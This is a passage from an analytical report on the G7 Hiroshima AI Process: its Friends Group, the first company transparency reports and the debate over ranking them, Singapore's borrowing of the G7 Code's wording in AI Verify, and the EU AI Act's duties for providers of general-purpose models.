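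**Audit and certification.** EY (2023), one of the world's largest accounting firms, favoured combining self-assessment with external assessment. For high-risk and "frontier" uses, it wanted independent experts to certify that a developer was following the principles. It argued that the principles would not be credible without effective monitoring, and that certification could make users trust AI more and adopt it faster. The argument about credibility is sound, though EY sells assurance services and so had a commercial interest in recommending external assessment.

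Auditing compliance with the Code would have been difficult in practice because auditors need definite criteria. EY itself asked for clearer definitions of terms such as "advanced AI system" and "incident", nine months before participants in the pilot made much the same request. Without these definitions, a certificate would mostly have reflected the auditor's own view of what counts as "appropriate".

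EY also thought that companies would be reluctant to share their systems' weaknesses widely, and suggested sharing them with similar companies or confidentially with a trusted expert body. Experts might have learned more that way than from public reports, but customers and researchers would have learned less. The OECD chose publication, so companies will leave out what they don't want competitors or attackers to read.

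The pilot form would have suited scoring better than version 1 does, because researchers can easily tally yes-or-no answers and ticked boxes. Scores would have made companies easier to compare, which was one of the OECD's aims. But a single scale would be unfair to organisations as different as a foundation model developer and a consultancy, and companies objected when researchers later proposed ranking the reports.

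The G7 had already created a much stronger system in 1989, when it set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering. The Task Force periodically assesses how well countries follow its recommendations and puts those that fall short on a "grey list" or "black list", which can reduce the flow of money into them. Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* recommended that the Process learn from it, for example by having national AI safety institutes give the principles "teeth".

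Shankar, writing for an institute that offers AI assessments and certification, did not think the lists themselves would transfer easily. The equivalent penalty would be to restrict a country's access to advanced AI or cloud computing, and the G7 members would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection. The lists also pressure governments, whereas the Code addresses developers.

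Mandatory filing would have dealt with the biggest gap in the Trento plan, which is that developers can avoid monitoring by not volunteering. But each G7 member would have had to pass a law or use existing powers, and Japan and the United States had not agreed to legislate. Industry groups were also wary of heavy rules. At Cernobbio, Tech7 (2024), which represents technology associations from the G7 countries, called for any regulation to be "pro innovation and risk based".

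A more modest option would have fit within the G7's political limits. Bogen and colleagues recommend that reports disclose whether anyone has independently audited parts of them, who did so, when, and what they found. Readers could then tell which claims an outsider had checked, and the OECD would not have to judge any company. Version 1 has a question about outside expertise in assessing risks, but none about audits of the report itself.

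## Countries and organisations outside the G7, from May 2024

In their 2023 work plan, the G7 governments promised to seek other countries' support for the Guiding Principles and the Code. Japan took on most of this work. On 2 May 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, which Japan was chairing. The Group started with 49 members, including the G7 countries and the EU.

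### What a country agrees to

*Supporters*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the Group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process". This definition does not require a government to pass a law, adopt the Code as national policy or encourage its companies to file reports.

In Kishida's more ambitious version, the members would work with Japan to implement the Guiding Principles and the Code, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. But the Code lets each jurisdiction choose its own approach, so a government could argue that its existing policies were enough.

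Joining seems to be informal. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026) dates the country's membership to May 2024, but the Japanese ministry announced it that September. Membership alone did not make a country's companies eligible to use the Reporting Framework, because the OECD had its own rules on which countries were eligible.

The Japanese ministry hosts the Group's meetings and keeps the membership lists. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the ministry, chaired both the Group and the OECD's Digital Policy Committee as of July 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025).

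### Members and absentees

The Friends Group had 69 countries and the EU as members by August 2026, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that cites the ministry's list. The site also gives the latest figure for the Partners' Community, a parallel group for companies and other organisations.

| Date | Friends Group, including the EU | Partners' Community |
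|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | Not yet launched |
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 (Friends), October 2026 (partners) | 70 | 52 |

About three-quarters of the first members were OECD countries. The ministry's *News & Updates* records that Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined during 2024. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt had joined by October 2025, according to the ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025). Of these nine later members, only Israel belongs to the OECD.

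By then the Group included every EU country, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The United States was still listed nine months after President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI, so governments with very different domestic policies can evidently be members.

China, Russia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were not on the October 2025 list, and Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria were the only African members. Brazil attended the Group's March 2026 meeting as an observer.

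In July 2026 China, Russia and Brazil were among the 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. Four members of the Friends Group, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia, were also founding members, according to *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026). These four governments do not seem to think that supporting the G7's texts requires them to choose between rival camps.

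### The Partners' Community

Japan launched the Partners' Community at the Friends Group's first in-person meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025. The partners include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and large Japanese companies such as NEC and SoftBank, as well as the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and the non-profit SaferAI. Meta was not on the October 2025 list. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, and AI Assurance, a Japanese company, joined in October 2026.

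Partners support the spirit of the Process and help with the Friends Group's activities. In practice, they attend meetings, run seminars, exhibit products and publish information about how they govern AI. Companies probably join partly to meet officials from dozens of governments.

The definition of a partner does not require reporting on the Code, even for partners that develop advanced AI systems. Some partners, such as the World Bank, do not develop such systems. In October 2026 there were 52 partners, and 31 organisations had published reports under the revised questionnaire.

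The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit that became a partner in the Process in 2025, told the G7 that June that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It asked the governments to turn the principles into enforceable rules.

### The Action Plan of March 2026

At first the Friends Group mainly exchanged information online. About 40 countries and regions sent senior officials to the February 2025 meeting, according to *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025), a notice from the Japanese state research institute NICT. The second in-person meeting took place in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. The Group had grown to 66 members by then, but only 34 took part, nine of them at ministerial level, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second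 In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026).

The main result was an Action Plan for the coming year. In it, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) set out five kinds of voluntary work:

- **Workshops** on the OECD AI Principles and the Reporting Framework. The OECD, Japan and Thailand lead these.
- **Training and information sharing on governance.** Japan, Egypt, Singapore and various partners hold seminars, and partners publish material on their websites.
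- **A study of interoperability.** Volunteers compare the Process with their own rules, or compare two other frameworks.
- **Sharing examples of AI use**, particularly for social problems.
- **Building skills.** The World Bank and Japan run "AI Academy" courses in Japan for members of the Group, and others run programmes for students and young people.

Only four of the 66 members (Japan, Thailand, Singapore and Egypt) lead any of these measures. Partners carry out much of the remaining work. An annex to the plan gives details from 20 organisations. Only two of these, from Singapore and Thailand, are government bodies representing Friends Group members other than Japan.

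Some of the promises in the annex are specific enough to check. Thailand would hold a second workshop with the OECD to test a prototype policy toolkit and gather views from Southeast Asia. SaferAI would hold a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI in the first half of 2026, and Adobe would organise a seminar on content provenance in the second half. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea would publish a working paper comparing the Reporting Framework with how schools govern themselves.

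Other entries mostly describe what companies were already doing without the Action Plan, though the information may be useful to other members. Anthropic lists its safety policy and its existing website for model documentation, and Autodesk reports publishing more than 40 "transparency cards" about AI features in its products.

The plan sets no common budget and no procedure for reporting progress, so outsiders have to check each promise separately. The Center for AI and Digital Policy promised a web page on the Process, a webinar and newsletter coverage. The web page now exists, with a timeline and links to the main documents.

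There is less public evidence for the more substantial measures. The World Bank announced the AI Academy at the March meeting, but that does not show how many officials the academy has trained or what they learned. The G7's ministers welcomed the plan in May 2026, when it was too early to judge its results.

### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore provides better evidence that the Code has influenced another country's guidance. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation publish a voluntary framework that companies can use to assess their AI systems. For each recommended practice, a company ticks "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and keeps documents to support its answer.

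Singapore released the first version in 2022, before the Code existed, so the framework as a whole does not come from the G7. In May 2025 it published an expanded version that also covers generative AI. Several passages in the new AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* are almost identical to passages in the Code:

| Wording in both documents | G7 Code | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|
| "sufficiently clear and understandable to enable deployers and users as appropriate and relevant" | Action 3, on public reports | Process 1.1.6 |
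| "at several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle in particular before deployment" | Action 1, on testing | Process 4.1.1 |
| "to ensure that staff are familiar with their duties" | Action 5, on risk policies | Process 9.5.3 |
| "an identifier of the service or model that created the content" | Action 7, on provenance | Process 4.9.1 |
| "to know when they are interacting with an AI system" | Action 7, on labels | Process 1.1.3 |

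The match on public reporting continues for another sentence and a half. The G7 Code lists the results of red-teaming among the things a transparency report should include. AI Verify's process on testing repeats those words as a separate sentence with no main verb, which suggests that someone pasted them in from the Code's list.

Neither the framework document nor its web page acknowledges that Singapore used the Code's wording. The document describes AI Verify as consistent with frameworks from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the EU, the OECD and the United States, and does not mention the G7 or Hiroshima. On the web page, the AI Verify Foundation lists the Code among four documents to which it has "mapped" AI Verify, meaning that it has matched their contents with AI Verify's.

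Singapore has been more open about its work with the United States. The AI Verify Foundation's *News* page lists a published crosswalk (a table of corresponding items) between AI Verify and American guidance on generative AI, but no equivalent for the Code.

Singapore also made the borrowed material more practical. The Code is for developers of the most advanced systems, but AI Verify is also for companies that build or run ordinary AI applications. A bank could use it to assess a customer-service chatbot, for example. AI Verify also suggests evidence for each practice. For public reporting, this includes the origin and history of training data, which the Code does not ask developers to disclose. Elsewhere, it includes a plan to halt development or deployment if a system poses unacceptable risk.

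This clearly shows the Code's text spreading, but it is weaker evidence of the Friends Group's influence. Although Singapore was one of the first members, the Code was already public, and any government could have copied it without joining.

The Group may influence the next step more directly. In the Action Plan, Singapore and Japan pledged to map the Code to ASEAN's expanded guide on AI. If they complete the mapping, companies in Southeast Asia could see which parts of the Code they already cover by following the regional guide.

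### How much the membership figures mean

The Group's growth may be a sign that countries that did not write the Code are adopting its norms. The Singapore case and the number of new members from outside the OECD support this reading. A government with few AI specialists can save a lot of work by starting from an existing text, and its companies benefit if the result resembles what other countries use. Regular meetings may also help officials learn how to apply the text, although this would be hard to measure.

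A more sceptical reading is that governments join because membership requires almost nothing of them. The United Arab Emirates' AI minister announced that the country had been "selected" for the Group and called this a "momentous stride", according to The National's *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2024). Membership can bring prestige before a government has done anything to implement the Code.

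Other diplomatic initiatives on AI also often attract many participants. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Southeast Asian Countries Advance International AI Collaboration and Adoption* (2026), 91 countries and international organisations had signed the declaration from India's AI summit by 21 February 2026, more than have joined the Friends Group in over two years.

The sceptics have the stronger case on the membership total, since a country counts toward it whether or not it does anything. It would be more informative to count the members that refer to the Code in their own guidance, as Singapore does, or those whose companies file reports. 春夏冬 similarly notes in relation to Japan's plans to expand the Group that a broader membership does not by itself lead to more reporting.

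### A club of rich democracies?

A related objection is that a few rich democracies set the terms and then invited everyone else to agree. The timing supports this, since countries such as Kenya and Cambodia joined only after the G7 had finished the texts. Under the Group's published definition, members have no vote on revising those texts.

Japan has replied that the Process should help every country benefit from AI. At the March 2026 meeting, Japanese officials spoke of "co-creation" and of building AI ecosystems with countries in the Global South. The AI Academy fits this approach, and so does a week-long visit to Japan that month by AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the visit in *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026).

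This help could be valuable to countries that lack trained staff and computing power. It also serves Japan's interests, because the visitors saw Japanese companies' AI products and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has made AI central to the country's growth strategy. But training in how to use AI gives a government no say over the Code. In October 2026 Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, described the Friends Group as a way to share the G7's values globally, which is close to how the objectors describe it.

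Japan could answer the objection more directly by giving the Group's members a formal role in the next revision of the Code. The G7 has already promised to consult outsiders when it updates the text, and the Group's meetings would be an obvious place to do so.

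## 2025: the first company reports and what they showed

The first organisation to report under version 1 was MGOIT, a Romanian company with fewer than ten employees. The OECD's register dates its report 15 February 2025, eight days after the launch. Most of the large companies filed within about a week of the mid-April deadline, and the OECD published the first 19 reports at the end of that month. *A milestone in international AI transparency*, by OECD staff, called them an "unprecedented resource" for understanding how organisations govern AI.

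TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed in May, and five other organisations filed between October and December. The total was still 25 when the OECD replaced version 1 in May 2026.

### Who filed and who did not

| Country | Reports by the end of April 2025 | Reports by the end of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 7 | 9 |
| United States | 6 | 7 |
| Germany | 2 | 2 |
| Canada | 1 | 2 |
| Israel, Romania and South Korea | 1 each | 1 each |
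| Denmark and India | 0 | 1 each |
| Total | 19 | 25 |

Japan and the United States account for 16 of the 25 reports. No organisation from Britain, France or Italy filed under version 1, although Italy had overseen the questionnaire's design. According to Bogen and colleagues, organisations from 13 countries in the Friends Group, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, were not eligible to file, even though their governments supported the Process.

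Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports available in late November 2025. They classed 18 of the organisations as large (at least 250 employees), three as medium-sized and three as micro enterprises (fewer than ten employees). The large class therefore includes both the Israeli developer AI21 Labs and Microsoft. The 25th organisation, the Indian IT company Infosys, is also large.

The filers also had different roles. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and ten took a mixed or different approach. They included telecoms operators, IT services firms, a South Korean preparatory school and a German consultancy that described how it advises its clients. The G7 wrote the Code for developers of the most advanced systems, but only a few of the 25 filers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were building the world's most capable models.

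All 13 companies that had pledged at the launch to file a report did so, twelve in April and Amazon on 31 October.

The OECD lists 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the questionnaire, and nine of them did not file under version 1: Databricks, DFKI, iGenius, Leonardo, LNE, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenText and SaferAI. Some of these absences matter little, because a testing laboratory like LNE or a non-profit like SaferAI has few advanced AI systems of its own to report on. Meta and Mistral AI are the important exceptions, because both develop foundation models and helped shape the questions. Elon Musk's company xAI, which was not on the task force, did not file either.

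### Three studies of the reports

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which the OECD published on 25 September 2025, Perset and Fialho Esposito summarised the practices that 20 organisations had described in their reports. The last five organisations filed after that, so the analysis does not cover their reports, although a later OECD web page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the impression that it covers all 25.

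Under its own rules, the OECD does not verify developers' answers. But when it announced the analysis, the OECD (2025) stated that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but the reports show only that developers said they were taking such steps.

The second study, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), was based on online interviews with people at 11 of the first 19 organisations in April and May 2025. Most of the interviewees had drafted their company's report. The researchers promised anonymity and spent 30 to 45 minutes with each company. On 3 June they discussed their findings at the University of Tokyo with most of the interviewees, along with Japanese officials and academics.

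Seven of the 11 companies were Japanese and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The researchers contacted the other eight organisations, including Anthropic, AI21 Labs and all three micro enterprises, but could not arrange interviews, in some cases because nobody replied. The study covers every Japanese company in the first round but no small organisation. Because of scheduling problems, some companies shared an interview session, which may have made their staff less frank.

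Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, published the broadest study in January 2026. They read the 24 reports and interviewed people who helped design the framework, civil society representatives and staff at major companies. They also received 110 responses to a survey they advertised on LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels.

The survey included people outside the organizations that filed reports, but its respondents were not a representative sample. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. General awareness is probably lower, since people who answer a survey about AI reporting are likely to be interested in the subject.

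Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had joined Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. Brookings discloses both facts and states that donations did not influence the findings. The study is more critical of the reports than the OECD's summaries are.

### Length, scope and links

The reports range from 9 pages, by the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, to 60, by Microsoft. The median is about 18 pages, according to the page counts in Bogen and colleagues' appendix. All nine Japanese reports have between 10 and 18 pages.

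A report's length is a poor guide to its content. TELUS Digital's report is the second longest, at 43 pages, even though the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. MGOIT's report has 22 pages and Anthropic's has 10.

The reports also differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details about particular models, and one focused mainly on a model. This makes it hard to compare, say, a telecoms company's ethics committee with a developer's tests of a single chatbot. A customer who wants to know whether a company tested a specific product may find only a general description of its testing.

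This was partly because the questionnaire was unclear. Several people told Ema and colleagues that they could not tell what some questions were for, how much detail to give, or whether to write about models or company policy. Those whose companies both build and use AI were unsure which role to put first. Others saw an advantage in the vagueness because it let companies report on small language models, AI agents and other systems that a narrow definition might have excluded.

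Companies also wrote for different readers. Ema and colleagues identified five audiences: international bodies, governments, business customers, the general public and the company's own staff. An engineer at a corporate customer and a student looking for a job need different information, so some of the variation is reasonable. The researchers suggested that each organisation state its intended readers at the top of its report.

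About a third of the 24 reports linked extensively to outside pages, and about a third referred readers back to earlier answers. Some organisations used links to supplement their answers, others to replace them. Larger firms, which had already published a lot about their practices, tended to link more. Bogen and colleagues concluded that companies under intense public scrutiny, which could easily have written detailed answers, sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones.

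### Three answers about severe risk

The first item in the questionnaire asks how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks", a term the Code does not define. OpenAI, Anthropic and the telecoms and IT company NTT gave very different answers.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) starts with the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy that classifies models by their dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys the model, and at the "Critical" level it must have them before it develops the model further. OpenAI also sorts risks by likelihood and impact into those it can accept, those it must reduce, and unacceptable ones that require it to redesign the system, escalate the matter or avoid the risk. Its examples include a model's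 ability to help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks.

These levels are capability thresholds, which neither the Code nor version 1 covers, so the companies went further here than the G7 had asked. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the September analysis, notes that developers of highly capable models have adopted such thresholds more generally. But OpenAI's answer does not explain what a model must be able to do to count as "High", or when safeguards are sufficient. Those details are in its Preparedness Framework.

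NTT's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in two sentences. The group uses a common checklist to sort AI uses into three levels of risk: unacceptable (which it prohibits), high and limited. Elsewhere, NTT says it took its risk definitions from the EU AI Act and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. It gives no example of a prohibited use and never mentions chemical or biological weapons.

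The main difference is that OpenAI's thresholds apply to what a model can do, while NTT classifies what people use AI for. If a model were good at writing malicious software, OpenAI would assess that ability whatever the product was for. A system like NTT's might classify a customer-service chatbot built on the same model as a limited risk, because customer service is a fairly harmless use. Either approach can be sensible for the company using it, but a reader can't compare one company's risk levels with the other's.

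NTT's approach suits a company that mostly builds services on existing models. Many of its answers concern retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and a language model uses them to write a response. NTT wrote that it does not currently train or fine-tune the models in these systems, but it also described how it filters data for the language models it provides and how it is researching a lightweight model for Japanese. It is therefore unclear whether to judge some of its answers by the standards for developers or for deployers.

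Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has the shortest answer, which only refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices. Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 33 do little more than point to other pages.

Linking to the hub is defensible, because participants in the pilot had asked the OECD to allow links, and a company that already maintains a detailed website gains little by copying it into a form. But Anthropic updates the hub with each new model, so a later reader may not find the information that was there in April 2025. That makes it hard to see how the company's practices have changed, which is one of the main reasons for reporting every year.

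### Testing, training data and labels

OpenAI and NTT also gave very different answers on other parts of the Code:

| Subject | OpenAI | NTT |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | More than 100 outside red-teamers for GPT-4o, and tests by government institutes and independent laboratories | Seeks outside red-teaming for language models that the general public uses; its own staff check systems for specific organisations |
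| Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities | Runs a bounty scheme | Has none |
| Public reports | System cards for major launches | Gives test results to customers; plans a transparency report |
| Sources of training data | Describes them only in general terms, citing trade secrets | Does not disclose them |
| Marking AI-generated content | Adds credentials to images and video | Has no marks on text; deals with the matter in service agreements |

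OpenAI's answer on testing is one of the more useful ones because it is specific enough to check. The company wrote that the GPT-4o testers came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model for several months before release. It also named some of its outside testers, including the British and American government institutes, so an outsider could ask them whether the answer was accurate.

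Both companies disclose little about their training data, which the Code allows. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, based on the first 19 reports, found that transparency about training data was inconsistent. Some developers documented their data thoroughly for models whose weights they had released, while companies that sell to other businesses tended to be less open. These companies often share information with customers privately or in contracts, which may work well for the customers but does not help researchers or members of the public whom the system affects.

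NTT said it does not mark text as AI-generated because a label might affect the user's experience. The Code's exception is for technical feasibility, not user experience. NTT added that it would look at the available tools if it began to offer image generation.

NTT was not unusual in this. The OECD found that most organisations tell users about AI through their policies or the design of their products, but that the use of watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials was still limited outside some large firms. This is one of the more disappointing results, because governments had ranked disinformation as their greatest worry in 2023. However, many of the organisations that filed reports don't run public image or video generators, so they need these tools less than Google or OpenAI does.

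### Few figures, and plans mixed with practices

Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, test scores or other results. In its answer about metrics, for example, OpenAI mentioned how often outputs were flagged and how performance differed between demographic groups, but gave no numbers for either. Its figures on the GPT-4o testers are a useful measure of its effort, but not of how safe the model was afterwards.

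OpenAI and other large developers publish test results in their system cards, so readers can find some of the figures missing from the G7 reports, but they have to look model by model. For organisations without system cards, the G7 report may be the only public source, so missing figures matter more.

The questions allowed such answers. A company can truthfully write that it has a privacy policy without explaining how it removes personal details from training data. Bogen and colleagues found that answers about responsibility and risk were even less specific. Companies described committees and procedures but said little about who could stop a release or what they would do if a safeguard failed.

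Most organisations also failed to distinguish clearly between measures they had already introduced and those they were planning or testing, so a reader might count a safeguard that does not exist yet.

NTT, a welcome exception, said that it had no bounty scheme and had not yet introduced a transparency report. It planned to set up help desks to receive reports of malfunctions in its document-based systems, and to consider later whether these systems needed regular checks for vulnerabilities. NTT's answers are more informative than those of some companies that wrote more vaguely, even though they make it look less prepared.

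The Code was only one influence on what companies reported. NTT lists the Code, the EU AI Act and Japan's domestic guidelines among its sources for risk definitions. Hersey (2025), commenting on the OECD's analysis in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that organisations emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company that prepares for a binding EU law may follow much of the Code without having changed anything because of the G7.

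### The dispute over ranking

At the Tokyo meeting in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking and a set of criteria for evaluating the reports. Some participants objected strongly because they feared that simple scores would discourage companies from taking part in a voluntary scheme.

The OECD's summary of the September analysis adds that ranking "could penalise honesty". If companies lost points for admitting gaps, they could score better by describing their practices vaguely. A scorer who only counted safeguards, for example, would mark NTT down for having no bounty scheme or transparency report, even though the company was unusually open about lacking them.

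Ema and colleagues largely accepted the objection. They cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people try to score well on it, and argued that companies should get credit for being transparent at all. They also thought a fair evaluation would have to consider a company's industry and culture, and that audits might work better outside the framework.

The OECD seems to have overstated how many participants agreed that transparency should not become a competitive ranking exercise. It described "broad agreement", while Ema and colleagues wrote that "some participants" had objected to ranking. Most of the evidence also comes from people whose own reports would have been scored. They may still be right, but companies with weak practices have an interest in avoiding comparison.

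Critics worry that reports without any assessment cannot hold companies to account, and Bogen and colleagues agree that the framework's descriptive design limits its use for that purpose. If outsiders can't tell good practices from poor ones, a careful company's report does little for its reputation, and the exercise could come to look like public relations.

Others had raised similar concerns about voluntary pledges in general before anyone had filed a report. Speakers at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 called the results of such pledges patchy, according to Hersey (2025) in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*. They suggested that legislation might be needed to understand the risks clearly, although the G7's questionnaire would at least standardise the questions in the meantime.

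Google's report, dated 18 April 2025 in the register, illustrates the critics' point. It came nine days after Fortune reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Question 3a covers how a company's public documentation reflects significant new releases, but the OECD did not have to consider whether Google's answer was consistent with its handling of the Gemini release.

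The OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, a post in the business section of its AI website, takes the other side of the argument. It presents the reports as a "baseline of accountability" and compares them to the standardised risk disclosures of large banks. The comparison is weak because regulators require banks to disclose specific figures and can act if these are false, while the G7 reports are voluntary and contain few figures. The post also describes the reports as comparable with one another, the quality that Bogen and colleagues found most lacking.

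The objection about honesty is a good argument against counting safeguards, but a scorer could avoid this problem by assessing how clearly companies answer. On such a scale, "we do not have this yet" would score higher than a paragraph about a commitment to best practice. This would reward NTT for its candour and give other companies a reason to imitate it. The scores still wouldn't show whether a company's practices were safe, and companies might learn to write clearly about trivial matters.

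Scoring companies within groups of similar ones would be fairer than using a single scale for all 25 organisations, but with so few reports, some groups would have only two or three members.

The reports are public, so anyone can rank them without the OECD's permission. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House pledges without asking for their consent. But companies can respond by not filing again, and a scheme with 25 participants would be much weaker if OpenAI, Google and Microsoft left. That gives the largest filers some power over how strict the OECD can be.

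Bogen and colleagues suggest minimum expectations for answers, more figures, and a website that lets users filter reports by size or type of organisation, but they do not recommend a ranking. They also want governments and large customers to consider treating a meaningful report as an advantage when they award contracts or funding. This would be a mild form of scoring, because someone would have to decide which reports are meaningful. It would also give companies a stronger reason to file, which a league table alone would not.

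The critics are more persuasive on accountability. A public report can help hold a company to account only if somebody compares it with a standard or with what the company did, and the OECD does neither. But the filers have a reasonable argument about timing, because a harsh ranking of the first 19 reports would probably have led to fewer reports the following year.

### Benefits inside the companies

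Filers have claimed that preparing a report was valuable in itself. According to the OECD, several participants found that it clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Many of the people who spoke to Ema and colleagues also mentioned internal benefits. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* presents such feedback as evidence that the framework builds organisations' internal capacity as well as transparency.

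This evidence comes almost entirely from the organizations that filed reports, and often from the employees who wrote them. They have some reason to describe their work as worthwhile. The Tokyo interviews did not include companies that considered filing and decided it was a waste of time. The interviews were anonymous, which makes the claims a little more credible, because no company could use them as publicity.

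The modest version of the claim is plausible. Several Japanese companies told Ema and colleagues that coordinating with other departments and explaining the process to them was a significant challenge. This coordination also meant that people from different departments had to discuss how their company manages AI risks. Some companies had to collect new information and write additional documents, which probably took much longer than the OECD's estimate of three to four hours.

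Other companies mainly rearranged information they had already published, and are less likely to have learned much about themselves. Anthropic, whose report contains 33 references to other pages, seems to be an example, although it was not among the companies interviewed.

There is much less support for the stronger claim that reporting leads companies to manage risks better. Neither the OECD's summaries nor the Tokyo study identifies a company that added a test, delayed a release or changed a safety policy because of the questionnaire. Better communication between departments could lead to such changes, or only to a better-written report.

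Bogen and colleagues asked filers whether the process had helped change their organisation's policies ("yes", "maybe" or "no") and how far the framework helped them manage risks in individual systems. They did not publish a count of the answers to either question. Their article says organisations "may" benefit internally, such as by finding gaps and consolidating policies. It recommends that future reports explain how a company's governance has changed and whether the framework was a reason.

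NTT's first report would be a good starting point for this kind of check because it contains plans that readers can compare with what the company did. If a later report describes working help desks and a published transparency report, NTT will have improved in at least two respects. It would still have to explain whether the questionnaire prompted these changes or only gave it a place to announce them.

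## The European Union turns similar commitments into law

A developer faces no penalty for filing a vague report with the OECD, or for filing none. But if it offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, it has legal duties on several of the same subjects, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine it for failing to meet them.

These duties come from the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, as one usable for many different tasks. The "provider" is normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, wherever it is based.

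### What the Act requires of model providers

The Act has two levels of duties. Since 2 August 2025 every provider has had to do four things, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
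- publish a summary of the content on which it trained the model.

Free and open-source models are mostly exempt from the first two.

The fourth duty goes well beyond the G7 Code. Under the Commission's template, a large provider has to list the top 10 percent of websites by the amount of content it collected from them. This is easier than the duty Yutaka Matsuo thought almost impossible in 2023, because the provider does not have to identify individual copyrighted works.

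According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify or fine-tune a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. A bank that adapts a rented model for its own customers will therefore usually not become a provider.

The second level covers models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A provider can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's order and California's law, so it covers more models.

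Pistillo and Stix point out that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet it. The Commission can therefore hear about a model while the provider is still training it, although the provider does not have to disclose the model's dangerous capabilities in the notice.

Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, sets out the additional duties for providers of these models. They must test the models, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming), and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers that hold them from attack. All four duties have counterparts in the G7 Code.

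### Whether the G7 Code shaped the Act

Laura Caroli, who had worked on negotiating the Act in the European Parliament, wrote in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the Act "is inspired by" the G7 Code. She was in a good position to know, but the article gives no example of a provision that came from the G7.

The dates suggest that the Code had a more limited influence on the EU law. The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online, more than four months before the G7 published the Code. That position already required developers of foundation models to reduce risks, involve independent experts in testing and make their models secure. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, reached their deal on 9 December, less than six weeks after the Code came out.

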